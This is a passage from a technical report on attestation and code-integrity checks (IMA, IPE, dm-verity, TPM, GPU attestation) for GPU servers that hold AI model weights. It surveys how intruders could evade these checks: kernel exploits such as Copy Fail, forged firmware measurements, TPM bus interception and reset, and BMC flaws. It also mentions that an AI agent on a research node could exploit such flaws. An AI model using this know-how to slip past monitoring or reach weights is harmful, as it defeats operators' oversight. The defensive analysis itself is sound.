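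With IMA measurement alone, a library that PyTorch compiles on the server still runs, but its digest isn't on the verifier's list, so a healthy server may fail attestation. If `/tmp` is a tmpfs volume and the policy skips tmpfs, IMA logs neither PyTorch's library in `/tmp` nor one that an intruder puts there.

Some software generates machine code directly in memory without saving it to a file. Examples are oneDNN and FBGEMM, which PyTorch can use for calculations on the CPU. IPE blocks this code, while IMA neither logs nor blocks it.

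A default-deny rule would therefore break several common ways of working:

- `torch.compile`, when it needs a library that isn't already in the image
- PyTorch extensions that compile their C++ code on first use
- newly installed Python packages that contain compiled libraries
- processor libraries that generate code in memory
- agents written in Java or JavaScript, whose engines usually compile code as they run

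The operator can avoid most of these failures by compiling in advance. A build machine with the same type of GPU runs the model, and the operator puts the resulting libraries and caches in the signed image. PyTorch can also export a model as a precompiled library. The operator should store this library unpacked, because IPE would block a loader that unpacked it into a temporary folder.

The caches work only with the software versions, GPU type and settings they were built with. An input of an unusual size can trigger a new compilation, which IPE would block during normal service. Before enforcing the policy, the operator should run a realistic range of requests in permissive mode and look for violations. IPE can't selectively allow code generated in memory, so the operator has to turn off the feature that generates it or replace the library.

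Model files can also contain code. PyTorch's older format for saved models uses pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default loads only weights and other simple data from these files, but programs can still request the old behaviour. dm-verity can detect changes to such a file, but IPE's execution rules don't apply to it. Formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and descriptions, so opening them doesn't run code from the file.

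### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a GPU and is unrelated to the Linux kernel. NVIDIA's libraries include thousands of ready-made GPU kernels, and Triton creates others at run time. Some come in an intermediate form that the driver translates for the GPU in use.

To run GPU code, a program passes it to the CUDA driver library, which has the code copied to the GPU's memory and queues a launch command. The Linux kernel helps set up the memory and the queue but doesn't inspect the code. IMA and IPE check files that the CPU will execute, and GPU code never runs on the CPU.

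A shared library's hash or signature covers any GPU kernels inside it. But an approved program can also read a GPU kernel from a data file, receive it over the network or generate it in memory, and in those cases none of the Linux mechanisms checks it as code.

A malicious GPU kernel can read the weights in the GPU memory of the program that launched it. It normally needs a CPU program to send them elsewhere, although some communication libraries let GPU code start network transfers itself. On an ordinary server, a malicious GPU kernel adds little to what an intruder who controls the serving program can already do, because that intruder can read the weights without GPU code.

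Checking GPU code matters more if the CPU never has the decrypted weights. In a draft design by Thiergart and colleagues, data arrives encrypted and only the GPU or other accelerator decrypts it. An intruder with root on the host then has to make the accelerator output the weights, so the draft requires accelerators to verify a signature on every piece of code before running it.

Signatures aren't enough, because an intruder could run approved functions in an unapproved order. For example, one function might copy data between two parts of GPU memory and another might send a result to the host. Both are harmless in normal use, but together they could leak the weights. The draft suggests two defences. The accelerator's firmware could allow only an approved sequence of functions, or the operator could combine functions into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data, individually or together.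 Combining functions doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but it may complicate the software.

Current GPUs don't meet this requirement. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE on the processor for memory isolation and code verification. The draft also warns that hardware security features take years to develop, so organisations have to involve manufacturers early.

### GPU firmware and NVIDIA's attestation report

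GPU firmware has stronger protection than GPU kernels. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studies NVIDIA's H100 in confidential computing mode, in which the GPU exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine. Several small processors inside the GPU start in sequence, and each runs only firmware with a valid signature. Some of this firmware comes with the Linux driver, which sends it to the GPU at start-up. If an intruder replaces those files with firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, the GPU won't run it.

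The GPU can also prove which firmware it is running. A verifier program in the virtual machine checks this as follows:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates that connects the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute another, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It requests a signed report from the GPU. The GPU derives the signing key from a secret built into the chip and from measurements of its firmware.
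3. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and compares the hashes.
5. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to its ready state.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values, so the operator doesn't have to collect them. A match shows that NVIDIA released that firmware version, but it may still have known flaws, so the operator should also set a minimum version.

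The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the programs on the server or the GPU kernels they launch. It includes the driver's version, but not a hash of the modules running in the Linux kernel. A hardware report on the virtual machine has to cover the server's software. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) points out that the program launching GPU kernels also handles the weights and users' text, so the processor needs the same protection as the GPU.

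A remote verifier should check both the processor's report and the GPU's, because an intruder with root in the virtual machine could tamper with a local verifier. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party verifies the two reports together, and the GPU releases its session keys only if both are valid. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, combines the GPU's and processor's evidence in one report per node. The processor's part covers the firmware, kernel, operating system programs and deployed application.

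Even a combined report describes only how the machine started. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, stresses that attestation of the initial state doesn't show whether someone has compromised the machine since. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats malicious virtual machine images, vulnerable inference code, side channels and physical attacks as out of scope. Confidential computing mainly protects the weights from the cloud provider and others who control the host. Inside the virtual machine, an intruder faces the same Linux checks as on an ordinary server.

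Outsiders also can't fully inspect NVIDIA's system. Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU, but couldn't assess the main CUDA path because its software is closed source. They found unencrypted metadata on the path that carries commands to the GPU's control processor. A malicious host could alter this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands, but couldn't change their contents. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

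### Network cards and management controllers

GPU attestation doesn't cover the server's other devices. As with GPUs, measured boot covers a network card's option ROM but often not the firmware that runs on the card. In 2024, RAND called network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap in its SL4 requirement to audit the source code of all hardware.

Some network cards, often called data processing units (DPUs), have their own processors and run their own Linux systems. A cloud provider may use one to control a server's storage and network connections. Programs running on the DPU don't appear in the server's IMA log, so the operator has to check the DPU like a separate server, with its own Secure Boot, software policy and attestation.

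The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer, usually on the motherboard. It lets administrators turn the server on, open a remote console and update firmware, even when Linux isn't running. Linux can't check the BMC's programs, and an intruder who controls the BMC can attack the server without starting a program in Linux. The operator should ask for hardware that verifies the BMC's firmware independently and can report its measurements.

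### Coverage by type of code

The table assumes a strict configuration. A measured unified kernel image contains the root hash of the system image, and IPE uses the example policy. IMA logs programs, libraries, modules and firmware, and appraisal requires them to be signed. "Blocks" means that the mechanism stops unapproved code.

| Code | Measured boot | dm-verity with IPE | IMA measurement | IMA appraisal | NVIDIA GPU attestation |
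|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel and initrd | Records | Blocks kexec | Records kexec, with a rule | Blocks kexec, with a rule | No |
| GPU driver modules in the image | Through the root hash | Blocks | Records | Blocks | Version only |
| GPU firmware loaded by the driver | Through the root hash | Blocks | Records | Blocks | Records |
| Firmware stored on the GPU | Option ROM; the rest is optional | No | No | No | Records |
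| Firmware stored on network cards | Option ROM; the rest is optional | No | No | No | No |
| BMC firmware | Usually no | No | No | No | No |
| Compiled libraries and agents in the image | Through the root hash | Blocks | Records | Blocks | No |
| Python code in the image | Through the root hash | Blocks altered files | Only with a rule for reads | Only with a rule for reads | No |
| Python code elsewhere | No | Only if the interpreter requests a check | Same, or with a rule for reads | Same, or with a rule for reads | No |
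| Compiled libraries on network storage | No | Blocks | Records, but may miss changes | Blocks | No |
| Libraries compiled at run time | No | Blocks | Records an unknown digest | Blocks | No |
| Machine code generated in memory | No | Blocks | No | No | No |
| GPU kernels inside a library | As for the library | As for the library | As for the library | As for the library | No |
| GPU kernels generated or loaded as data | No | No | No | No | No |

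dm-verity with IPE covers the most types of code, but it also blocks the most legitimate software. IMA appraisal would let oneDNN generate code in memory, but an intruder inside an approved program could do the same.

### An inference node and a research node

An inference node can run under almost all of these restrictions. It serves one or a few models with the same software for days or weeks. The operator can put the driver, agents, Python code and precompiled libraries in one signed image, or mount the container's layers through dm-verity. The weights can stay on a separate encrypted disk, since they change on a different schedule from the software and a new model may need only a small update to the image.

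This makes changes slower, because even a small change to a program needs a new image, tests on each type of GPU and a restart. An engineer can't install a debugging tool on a faulty server and has to reproduce the fault on a test machine instead. An urgent fix that used to take minutes may take an hour or more. These delays are probably acceptable for a service with many identical servers, because operators already deploy most changes through automated builds.

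On a research node, engineers edit Python files, install packages and write new GPU kernels throughout the day. If building, testing and signing each change took 30 minutes, a researcher who tries 20 versions a day would spend ten hours waiting. An automatic service could sign code faster, but if it signs whatever an employee submits, the signature shows only who submitted it. That helps an investigation afterwards but doesn't stop an insider from running a program that copies weights.

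A large training run falls in between. Its code may stay the same for weeks, so the operator can require a signed image each time the job starts. But engineers sometimes have to change the code quickly after a crash or an unexpected result, and thousands of GPUs may sit idle while they wait for a new image. A procedure in which a second person approves the change and an automated system builds the image would keep this delay short, provided the team has practised it.

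Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, often need to read the weights directly. RAND notes that popular tools for this work don't meet even its SL3 rules because they give full access to the weights. The SL5 draft would allow the research inside an enclave, but only with code tested and signed beforehand. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

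For most other research, keeping the valuable weights off development machines is easier than locking those machines down. Researchers can develop code on open machines with a small model whose theft would matter little, then submit the finished code to a restricted node that holds the valuable weights. If they must run unreviewed code on a node with those weights, the operator can use IMA to log what runs, but a strict hardware limit on outgoing data will probably protect the weights better than an allowlist with many exceptions.

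## What an attacker with root or a kernel exploit can do

The Linux kernel performs nearly all the checks on a running GPU server, so the damage an intruder can do depends mainly on whether they control the kernel. On a permissive server, which accepts unsigned kernel modules and has lockdown off, root can take over the kernel. On a strict server, lockdown is on, the kernel requires signed modules, and root can't change or turn off the IPE and IMA policies. Root then has to exploit a flaw to get code into the kernel.

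| Action | Root on a permissive server | Root on a strict server | Code in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a new compiled program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run a new script with an approved interpreter | Yes | Yes, unless the interpreter requests a check | Yes |
| Change the running kernel | Yes | Only by exploiting a flaw | Yes |
| Keep a program out of IMA's log | Yes | Only through gaps in the policy | Yes |
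| Read decrypted weights in memory | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Erase what a PCR already records | No | No | No |

### Root on a permissive server

Garrett (2026), in *Linux Lockdown and Hibernation (again)*, describes other ways root can get into the kernel besides loading a module. Root can use a device that writes directly to memory to overwrite part of the kernel, or change processor registers that alter how the processor behaves.

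An attacker with root or a kernel exploit can change the kernel so that IMA and IPE no longer check programs, then run whatever they like. The model weights are even easier to reach, because root can read the serving program's memory through Linux's debugging interface without modifying the kernel.

### Root on a strict server

An intruder who steals an administrator's password for an inference node that runs from one signed image can't run programs from outside that image. But the image probably contains Python and tools for copying files and sending them over a network, which may be enough to steal the weights. These programs are all approved, so running them adds nothing unusual to IMA's log.

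Lockdown protects the kernel's memory but not other programs' memory. At the `integrity` level, root can still read most of the machine's memory through a file meant for debugging the kernel. The `confidentiality` level blocks that file, but root can still attach a debugger to the serving program. Yama, a kernel security module, has a setting that prevents this, even for root, until the next restart.

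Root may also be able to export the model through a legitimate function of the serving program, or request the weights key in the server's name, since the server still passes attestation. An operator can reduce these risks by leaving shells, debuggers and general copying tools out of the image, and by limiting outgoing data at a point outside the server, where root can't change the limit.

Root can also reach more kernel code than an ordinary account can, for instance by mounting file systems or reconfiguring the network, and any of that extra code might contain an exploitable flaw.

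### Code in the kernel

An intruder who runs code in the kernel can read every program's memory, hide files and running programs from tools on the server, and skip the IMA and IPE checks, but still can't remove an entry from a PCR. How much this helps a verifier depends on whether IMA logged anything before the takeover.

In the earlier example, PCR 10 held 67 after three approved entries. If the intruder starts the kernel exploit as a program file, IMA logs the file and extends PCR 10 before the program runs. The exploit can then delete the log entry but can't undo the extension. The remaining entries still produce 67, which no longer matches PCR 10, so the next attestation fails.

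Suppose the intruder exploits a flaw in an approved network service and attacks the kernel from inside that service. IMA logs nothing because no new file has run. The altered kernel then starts `collect`, the file-copying program from the attestation example, without calling IMA. PCR 10 stays at 67 and the log still has three entries. The TPM signs the PCR value together with the verifier's new nonce, and the server passes this check and every later one.

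After an attacker takes control of the kernel, the TPM's signature is still genuine and the quote still gives the correct PCR values. But those values no longer show what has run, because the attacker controls what the kernel sends to the TPM. The verifier can't tell when the attacker took control. The TPM also still releases any sealed key whose policy accepts the current PCR values.

A restart removes code that exists only in memory, and the new start-up measurements are meaningful again unless the intruder has changed something below the kernel, such as firmware. So it is worthwhile to restart regularly from a verified image even without signs of a break-in, although this doesn't help with weights the intruder has already copied.

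### Lockdown and hibernation

Lockdown has to close every route from root into the kernel, which can be difficult. Hibernation is one example. When a computer hibernates, Linux saves the contents of memory to swap space, the disk space it also uses when memory runs short. At the next start, a newly booted kernel copies the saved image back into memory and hands control to the old kernel in that image.

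According to Garrett, nothing ensures that the kernel wrote this image. Root could write an image containing an altered kernel and restart the machine. The kernel that starts first would pass Secure Boot's check and then replace itself with the altered one.

Lockdown therefore disables hibernation. Garrett (2026) calls this "a bad answer" in the abstract for a conference talk. Encrypting the swap space doesn't solve the problem, because root on a running system already has access to the decrypted contents. The slides for the talk, *Secure Hibernation in a Lockdown World*, add that the initrd sets up this encryption and usually has no signature, so an attacker could supply an initrd that uses a key they know.

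A TPM can create a key to protect the image, but root can ask the TPM for a key as well. Garrett's design lets the kernel prove that a key is its own:

1. Before any ordinary program can run, the kernel extends PCR 5 with an extra value. Older kernels don't do this, so an attacker can't boot one and use it to create a key that looks right.
2. The kernel reserves an additional PCR-like register in the TPM's storage and blocks other programs from changing it.
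3. The TPM creates a key that works only while this register holds the kernel's value.
4. The TPM also signs a record of the commands it carried out, which shows what both registers held when it created the key.
5. On resuming, the newly booted kernel checks the record before it decrypts the image.

Garrett describes the code as "implemented but hacky" and the design as somewhat convoluted. The design also needs strict control over access to the TPM, which is why Google gave up on it.

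GPU servers don't need to hibernate, so their operators lose nothing by leaving hibernation disabled. Hibernation is still a useful example for judging other features that run a kernel from stored data. With kexec, a distributor or operator can sign the new kernel in advance on another machine, but nobody can sign a hibernation image that way because its contents don't exist until the computer hibernates.

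### A disk that returns altered data

Even an intact kernel runs altered code if a hostile disk supplies that code after IMA has checked the file, which is one reason IPE's developers chose dm-verity. Bohling, Mueller and colleagues tested this attack on IMA with a simulated hostile disk in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2020). Their attacker controls only the disk or its firmware, perhaps by tampering with it during manufacture, shipping or maintenance, and doesn't need root or control over the TPM or boot settings.

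The attack works only if Linux reads part of the program from the disk a second time. When IMA hashes the file, it normally leaves a copy in the page cache, and the program runs from that copy. Linux therefore reads from the disk again only if it has discarded part of the copy to free memory.

The test used a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory, running Linux 5.4 with IMA appraisal in enforce mode. The disk returned genuine data on the first read and altered data afterwards. A test program waited two minutes while another program used up memory, then checked how much of its own contents had changed. The table gives the average share of altered data in the part of the program that holds its code.

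| Size of the test program | Other program uses 1 MiB | 128 MiB | 256 MiB | 384 MiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 64 MiB | 0% | 1% | 64% | 100% |
| 256 MiB | 12% | 48% | 84% | 100% |

The attack didn't need the wait when the program was 768 MiB, which was more than the machine's memory. The disk altered all but 14 of the program's 201,216 memory pages. A 1 MiB program that checked itself immediately after starting was unaffected, but when the researchers cleared the page cache and ran it again, all the data it checked was altered. IMA didn't detect any of these attacks, so a verifier would have seen only the genuine program's digest.

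The researchers acknowledge that IMA's original design doesn't cover hostile disks, and they consider small industrial controllers the most likely targets because they have little memory. A GPU server has far more memory, but it also reads very large files, and loading a dataset can push a rarely used program out of the page cache. The server then has to read the program from disk again to run it.

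dm-verity and fs-verity detect the attack because they also check the second read. Bohling and colleagues object that neither records anything in a TPM, which gives a remote verifier weaker evidence. Putting the dm-verity root hash in a measured kernel image largely answers the objection.

### Programs altered in the page cache

In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let an attacker change a file's copy in memory while the file on disk stays genuine. The first, Copy Fail, became public on 29 April. It lets any local user write four bytes of their choice into the page cache's copy of any file they can read.

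The disclosure site, copy.fail, credits the initial idea to Taeyang Lee of the security firm Xint, who suspected that the kernel's cryptographic code might mishandle cached file data. Xint's AI tool, Xint Code, then searched all of that code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most severe flaw it found.

The flaw comes from a 2017 change meant to make encryption faster. Linux lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions, and it can give those functions direct access to cached file data instead of a copy. LWN's *A security bug in AEAD sockets* (2026) notes that this data is in the same memory pages Linux uses whenever a program reads, maps or runs the file. One encryption function used its output area as scratch space and wrote four bytes past the end, into the cached file data.

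The kernel doesn't register this as a change to the file, so it never writes the altered data to disk. The original version returns when the kernel discards the page or the server restarts. In the meantime, an ordinary user can become root by altering a program that runs with root's privileges no matter who starts it. In the demonstration, the same short script did this on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE.

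On 7 May, Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two similar flaws in the kernel's networking code. No official patches existed at that point, according to the University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability "Dirty Flag"* (2026). Fragnesia followed within a week. Its disclosure, quoted in James's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026), credits William Bowling of the V12 team. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* reports that Kim said a patch for Dirty Frag had "accidentally activated" the new flaw. Red Hat counted four such flaws in about 14 days, including a further variant called DirtyDecrypt.

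Anyone who can run code under an ordinary account can exploit Copy Fail. On a research node, that includes every engineer and any AI agent that writes and runs its own experiments there.

### What each check would detect

Suppose an intruder alters the cached copy of an approved program in a signed dm-verity image. The results below follow from when each mechanism checks the program.

| Check | Detects the change? | Reason |
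|---|---|---|
| dm-verity | No | It hashed the genuine blocks as they came from the disk |
| fs-verity | No | Same, and its stored digest still describes the genuine file |
| IPE | No | The file still comes from a verified image |
| IMA, first run since start-up | Yes | It hashes the altered copy in the page cache |
| IMA, later runs | Normally no | It reuses its earlier result |
| IMA using fs-verity digests | No | It relies on the stored digest |
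| Examination of the disk afterwards | No | The disk never changed |

copy.fail says that IMA appraisal catches the altered program before it runs, provided that IMA is in enforce mode "with measurement-on-every-read". But IMA normally reuses its earlier result until the file system reports a change. In a test on an ordinary XFS disk, Lawler accessed a file repeatedly and got a single audit record until he updated the file's timestamp.

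Copy Fail bypasses the code that handles normal writes to files. The file's change counter and timestamp should therefore stay the same, so IMA would not hash the file again. IMA should catch a change to a program that hasn't run since start-up, but not to one it has already approved. An intruder who can run the program can get it approved and then alter it.

The XFS fault made IMA rehash programs on stacked file systems every time they started. This probably protected some servers by accident, because IMA should have detected an altered program. The fix removes that protection.

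Hashing at every start would still miss code that is already in use. A serving process may run for weeks with its libraries mapped into memory, and those mappings use the same cached pages. If an intruder alters a library's code in those pages, the process can run the altered code without opening a file or starting a program, so the kernel never calls IMA.

Ordinary tools that hash files to look for tampering have a better chance of detecting the alteration, because they also read through the page cache. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) says the alteration bypasses such tools, while copy.fail says they will probably detect it as long as the altered page is in memory. The second description is more precise, but a tool that runs once a night is unlikely to run while the altered page is in memory.

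Kernel modules are better protected than programs against tampering in the page cache. The kernel checks a module's signature against the bytes it is about to load, so an altered copy fails the check. An IPE rule checks only where the module came from, so an operator should require module signatures even if IPE already restricts modules to a verified image.

### The Talos case

Talos Linux, the container system without a shell, was a good test of how much locking down an operating system helps. GitLab's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, says an attacker who can start a container on a worker node can use Copy Fail to run code as root on the host. The attacker needs no special permissions in Kubernetes, the software that distributes containers across the cluster. All Talos versions before 1.12.7 are vulnerable.

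The attack is possible because containers on one machine share the page cache. The blogger obormot explains in *copy.fail: From kernel CVE to Kubernetes Container Escape* that if two container images share a layer, the kernel keeps one cached copy of each file in that layer. On Talos, a system container with full access to the host runs a network tool every few seconds, and an attacker's container can share the layer that holds this tool. If the attacker alters the cached copy of the tool, the system container runs the altered version.

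*Exploit Fail*, by Sidero Labs, the company behind Talos, argues that the flaw "barely scratches" the system. Talos has no Python interpreter, so the published script can't run on the host, and the host has no programs that run as root no matter which user starts them. By default, Talos also keeps users' containers off the machines that manage the cluster. Versions 1.12.7 and 1.13.0 already had the corrected kernel when the flaw became public.

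The company also concedes that an attacker could take over any container with host-level privileges, and that nobody can mitigate all of these cases individually. The two accounts don't really contradict each other, because operators who had updated were safe and the missing shell and interpreter didn't protect those who hadn't. Keeping users' containers off the management machines does little to protect an AI company's weights, which are on the worker nodes.

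Stricter limits on containers can help against kernel exploits. Sean Rickerd, a technical marketing manager at Red Hat, tested Fragnesia on the company's OpenShift container platform with a vulnerable kernel. Neither an ordinary container nor one running as root could perform the exploit's first step. Rickerd then gave a container nearly every privilege the platform offers, and SELinux still blocked a step the exploit needed. In an earlier test with Copy Fail, Rickerd became root inside a container but couldn't escape it.

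These tests show only that the particular exploits failed, and the kernel may still have been vulnerable. Fragnesia needs special networking privileges, which SELinux can deny. Copy Fail needs only a type of socket that gives access to the kernel's encryption functions, so CERT/CC recommends blocking that socket type for containers.

### Faster patches and smaller kernels

The kernel had other serious flaws in 2026 besides the page-cache flaws. A guest is an operating system inside a virtual machine, and the host is the system that runs the virtual machine.

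| Flaw | Made public | Attacker starts with | Attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | An ordinary account or container | Root, and sometimes other containers |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | An ordinary account | Root |
| Fragnesia | By 13 May | An ordinary account | Root |
| ITScape | June | A guest on an Arm server | Changes to the host kernel's memory |
| Januscape | 6 July | Root in a guest on an x86 server | Root on the host |
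| GhostLock | 7 July | An ordinary account | Root |

Distributors had a month to prepare for Copy Fail, but operators sometimes had less notice. Talos had no image with a corrected kernel when Januscape became public with a working exploit, according to Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026). Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026) called GhostLock the third such flaw in a week, and the same Talos update fixed all three.

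Installing a new kernel normally means restarting the server. Restarting 1,000 GPU servers in groups of 50, at 20 minutes per group, takes nearly seven hours. A large training run has to stop and resume from its last saved state. Some distributors offer live patches, which fix a running kernel without a restart, as SUSE did for Copy Fail.

Temporary workarounds are faster but can disable something the operator needs. The Dirty Frag workaround turns off kernel modules that some encrypted network connections use (InfoQ, 2026). Workarounds can also conflict with a locked configuration. If the code vulnerable to Copy Fail is built into the kernel, CERT/CC recommends a kernel command-line option that prevents it from starting. On a server with a signed unified kernel image, the operator may have to build and approve a new image to add that option.

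Removing risky code avoids these repeated emergencies. A kernel patch titled *crypto*, submitted in May 2026, makes Linux copy file data before encrypting it and describes the old method as "a frequent source of vulnerabilities". Talos plans to remove ordinary programs' access to the kernel's encryption functions by default. This is harder for general-purpose distributions because some existing programs still depend on that access.

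To address the whole family of flaws, Falcato proposed a setting in *fs/splice* that would stop programs from passing cached file data by reference unless they have permission to write to the file. This would block exploits that depend on passing data this way, even if they use a part of the kernel nobody has examined yet, but it might also break legitimate programs that rely on it.

An inference server runs a known set of programs, so its operator can remove more of the kernel than a general-purpose distribution can. Any kernel function that none of those programs uses is a candidate for removal.

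### A virtual machine for each tenant

A virtual machine has its own kernel and page cache, so an intruder who exploits Copy Fail in one can't alter programs in another. CERT/CC says virtualization effectively contains the flaw. Small virtual machines designed to replace containers add only about 125 milliseconds to a program's start, according to obormot. gVisor instead handles most of a container's requests in a separate program, so the container never reaches the vulnerable kernel code.

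This separation protects the weights only if the untrusted code and the weights are in different virtual machines. If a company runs an AI agent's code in the same virtual machine as its serving program, the two share a kernel, and Copy Fail works there as it would on a physical server.

The boundary between virtual machines can fail too. Januscape was a flaw that had been in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, for 16 years. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, an attacker with root in a guest could run code as root on the host and take over every other guest. The attack required the host to allow nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, says the public exploit demonstrated a host crash. A month earlier, Kim had disclosed ITScape, which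 Nobell calls the first escape of this kind on Arm processors.

Turning off nested virtualization, which most GPU workloads probably don't need, would have prevented the Januscape attack. An attacker needs one flaw to become root in the guest and a second to reach the host. Someone who rents the machine already has root and needs only the second. If the other guests are confidential virtual machines, the processor still keeps a compromised host from reading their memory.

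### Protecting the kernel from outside

A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can also protect a guest's kernel from attacks inside that guest. It marks the memory holding the kernel's code as read-only, using settings the guest can't change, so an intruder who exploits the kernel can't rewrite IMA's code or add their own. Windows has such a feature, called Memory Integrity, which Bohling and colleagues mention in their comparison of operating systems.

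Developers at Microsoft posted a similar design for Linux, called Heki, in 2023. This is probably the least mature of the defences for Linux servers, and a standard distribution may not include it.

Protecting the kernel's code does not protect its data. An intruder who can change kernel memory might switch IPE to permissive mode, or alter IMA's record that a file has passed its check, without changing any code. They could also read the model weights. Copy Fail would still work, because it changes cached files rather than kernel code.

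## Firmware, TPM and hardware compromise

A hypervisor can't protect a kernel if somebody has altered the firmware that starts them both. Altered firmware can change the hypervisor or the kernel in memory as it loads. It also survives a restart and a reinstall of Linux, because it is stored on a flash chip on the motherboard, not on the disk.

An attacker with root can sometimes rewrite the chip that holds the server's boot firmware from Linux, if the manufacturer left the chip writable or the update program has a flaw. The BMC can often rewrite it while the server is off, and a technician who opens the case can attach a programming device. On a rented physical server, the previous customer may have had root and left modified firmware behind.

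### The first code measures itself

On many machines, the first firmware code measures itself. Suppose the genuine code has the toy digest 25, which takes PCR 0 from 00 to 25. An altered version with the digest 40 can still send 25 to the TPM, so the TPM's quote matches the approved value. The altered firmware can then start a malicious boot loader and send the genuine loader's digest, so PCR 4 also matches its approved value.

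*BootKeeper* (Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier malware by Butterworth and colleagues that changed only 51 bytes to make modified firmware report the approved digest. It worked because some manufacturers didn't measure the first code to run at boot. Firmware can also fail to measure part of its code by mistake. An attacker can then hide a program in the unmeasured part, and the unaltered measuring code will still report the approved digest.

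BootKeeper analyses a firmware image for forged and incomplete measurements before anyone installs it. It checks that the measuring code uses a genuine hash function, passes the result to the TPM unchanged and covers all the code that can run. In tests, it detected both problems in a malicious image that the researchers had made, and one analysis took under two minutes. It found the code that writes to the TPM in 12 of 15 builds, including every build with the compiler settings that manufacturers typically use.

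Those tests covered two open-source firmware projects and the malicious image, so they don't show how many commercial servers have such faults. The tool also can't help if an attacker replaces the firmware after the operator has approved it.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) modified the firmware of a motherboard for AMD server processors. They replaced a module for the TPM, which they chose because their machine didn't use a TPM. The board accepted the unsigned change and started normally. They weren't testing measured boot, but an attacker who can replace that module on a server that uses a TPM can probably control what the TPM receives.

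### Attacks that leave the first code alone

Most known attacks start later, so some of them do change a PCR.

**Flawed loaders with valid signatures** defeat Secure Boot, as in BootHole and BlackLotus. In January 2025, the security company ESET disclosed another such loader, which several system-recovery products used. Microsoft had signed it, but it would run an unsigned program from a file on the disk. Microsoft has since revoked the loader. As with BootHole, a verifier can detect the loader from PCR 4, but the unsigned program may not have its own entry in the event log, because the loader didn't use the firmware's normal function for starting programs.

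**Leaked keys** let an attacker approve new boot code. In 2024, the firmware security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", whose private half had leaked. An attacker with root and that private key can add a certificate to Secure Boot's allow list, then install a loader signed with the certificate's key. The new certificate changes PCR 7, and the new loader changes PCR 4.

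A 2023 leak at the computer maker MSI included keys for Intel Boot Guard, the feature Intel processors use to check the first firmware code. On affected machines, an attacker who has such a key and can write to the flash chip can install altered firmware that passes this check. If the processor also measures the code, PCR 0 changes, but if it only checks the signature, the altered code can send the TPM the original firmware's digest.

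Parsing bugs let an attacker run code inside genuine firmware. LogoFAIL, which Binarly disclosed in 2023, was a set of flaws in the code that displays the manufacturer's logo at start-up. On vulnerable machines, an attacker with root could take control of the firmware by replacing the logo with a malicious image. PCR 0 covers the firmware's code but often not the image, so the PCR's value may not change. The attacker's code also runs before the boot loader, so it can forge later measurements.

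Some attacks that exploit firmware flaws leave evidence in the TPM's boot measurements. Bootkitty, experimental Linux malware from 2024, used LogoFAIL to add a machine-owner key, which a verifier could detect from PCR 14.

**BMC flaws** can give an attacker control of a server without a Linux account. In 2025, Eclypsium published a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC software that let anyone who could reach the BMC over the network bypass its login. CISA later listed the flaw as actively exploited. Altering the BMC's software normally changes no PCR. If an attacker uses the BMC to rewrite the motherboard's firmware, PCR 0 changes only when an earlier component still measures that firmware correctly.

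An operator should keep BMCs on a separate network that neither the serving software nor ordinary employees can reach. This also makes it harder for an intruder who takes over one server to reach the BMCs of the others.

### Attacks on the TPM

Even if the firmware sends the right digests, an attacker can target the TPM or its connection to the server.

#### Intercepting the bus

A separate TPM chip communicates with the processor over wires on the motherboard. Someone who attaches a device to these wires can read a disk key as the TPM releases it. In 2024, a hardware researcher did this on a laptop in under a minute with a microcontroller that cost about $10. A device that can also change the traffic could replace a malicious loader's digest with a genuine loader's digest.

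The TPM standard allows software to encrypt and authenticate the commands it sends to the TPM, and Linux has supported this for the kernel's own TPM traffic since version 6.10. This doesn't protect measurements that the firmware sends unencrypted before the kernel starts. An attacker needs access to the inside of the server, so the threat comes mainly from data-centre staff, repair companies and anyone who handles the machine during shipping.

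#### Resetting the TPM without restarting the server

Only a restart should clear the PCRs that record start-up, but in 2024 the firmware developer Mate Kukri showed that on some Intel machines, software could trigger the TPM's reset line while Linux was running. The manufacturers had failed to lock the setting that controls that line.

In the attestation example, PCR 10 held 78 after an intruder ran `collect`. Resetting the TPM would return PCR 10 to 00. The intruder could then send the three approved digests again (52, 17 and 33), which would bring the register to 67, and repeat the firmware's measurements from the event log. The agent could then send a log that omits `collect` but still matches a genuine quote.

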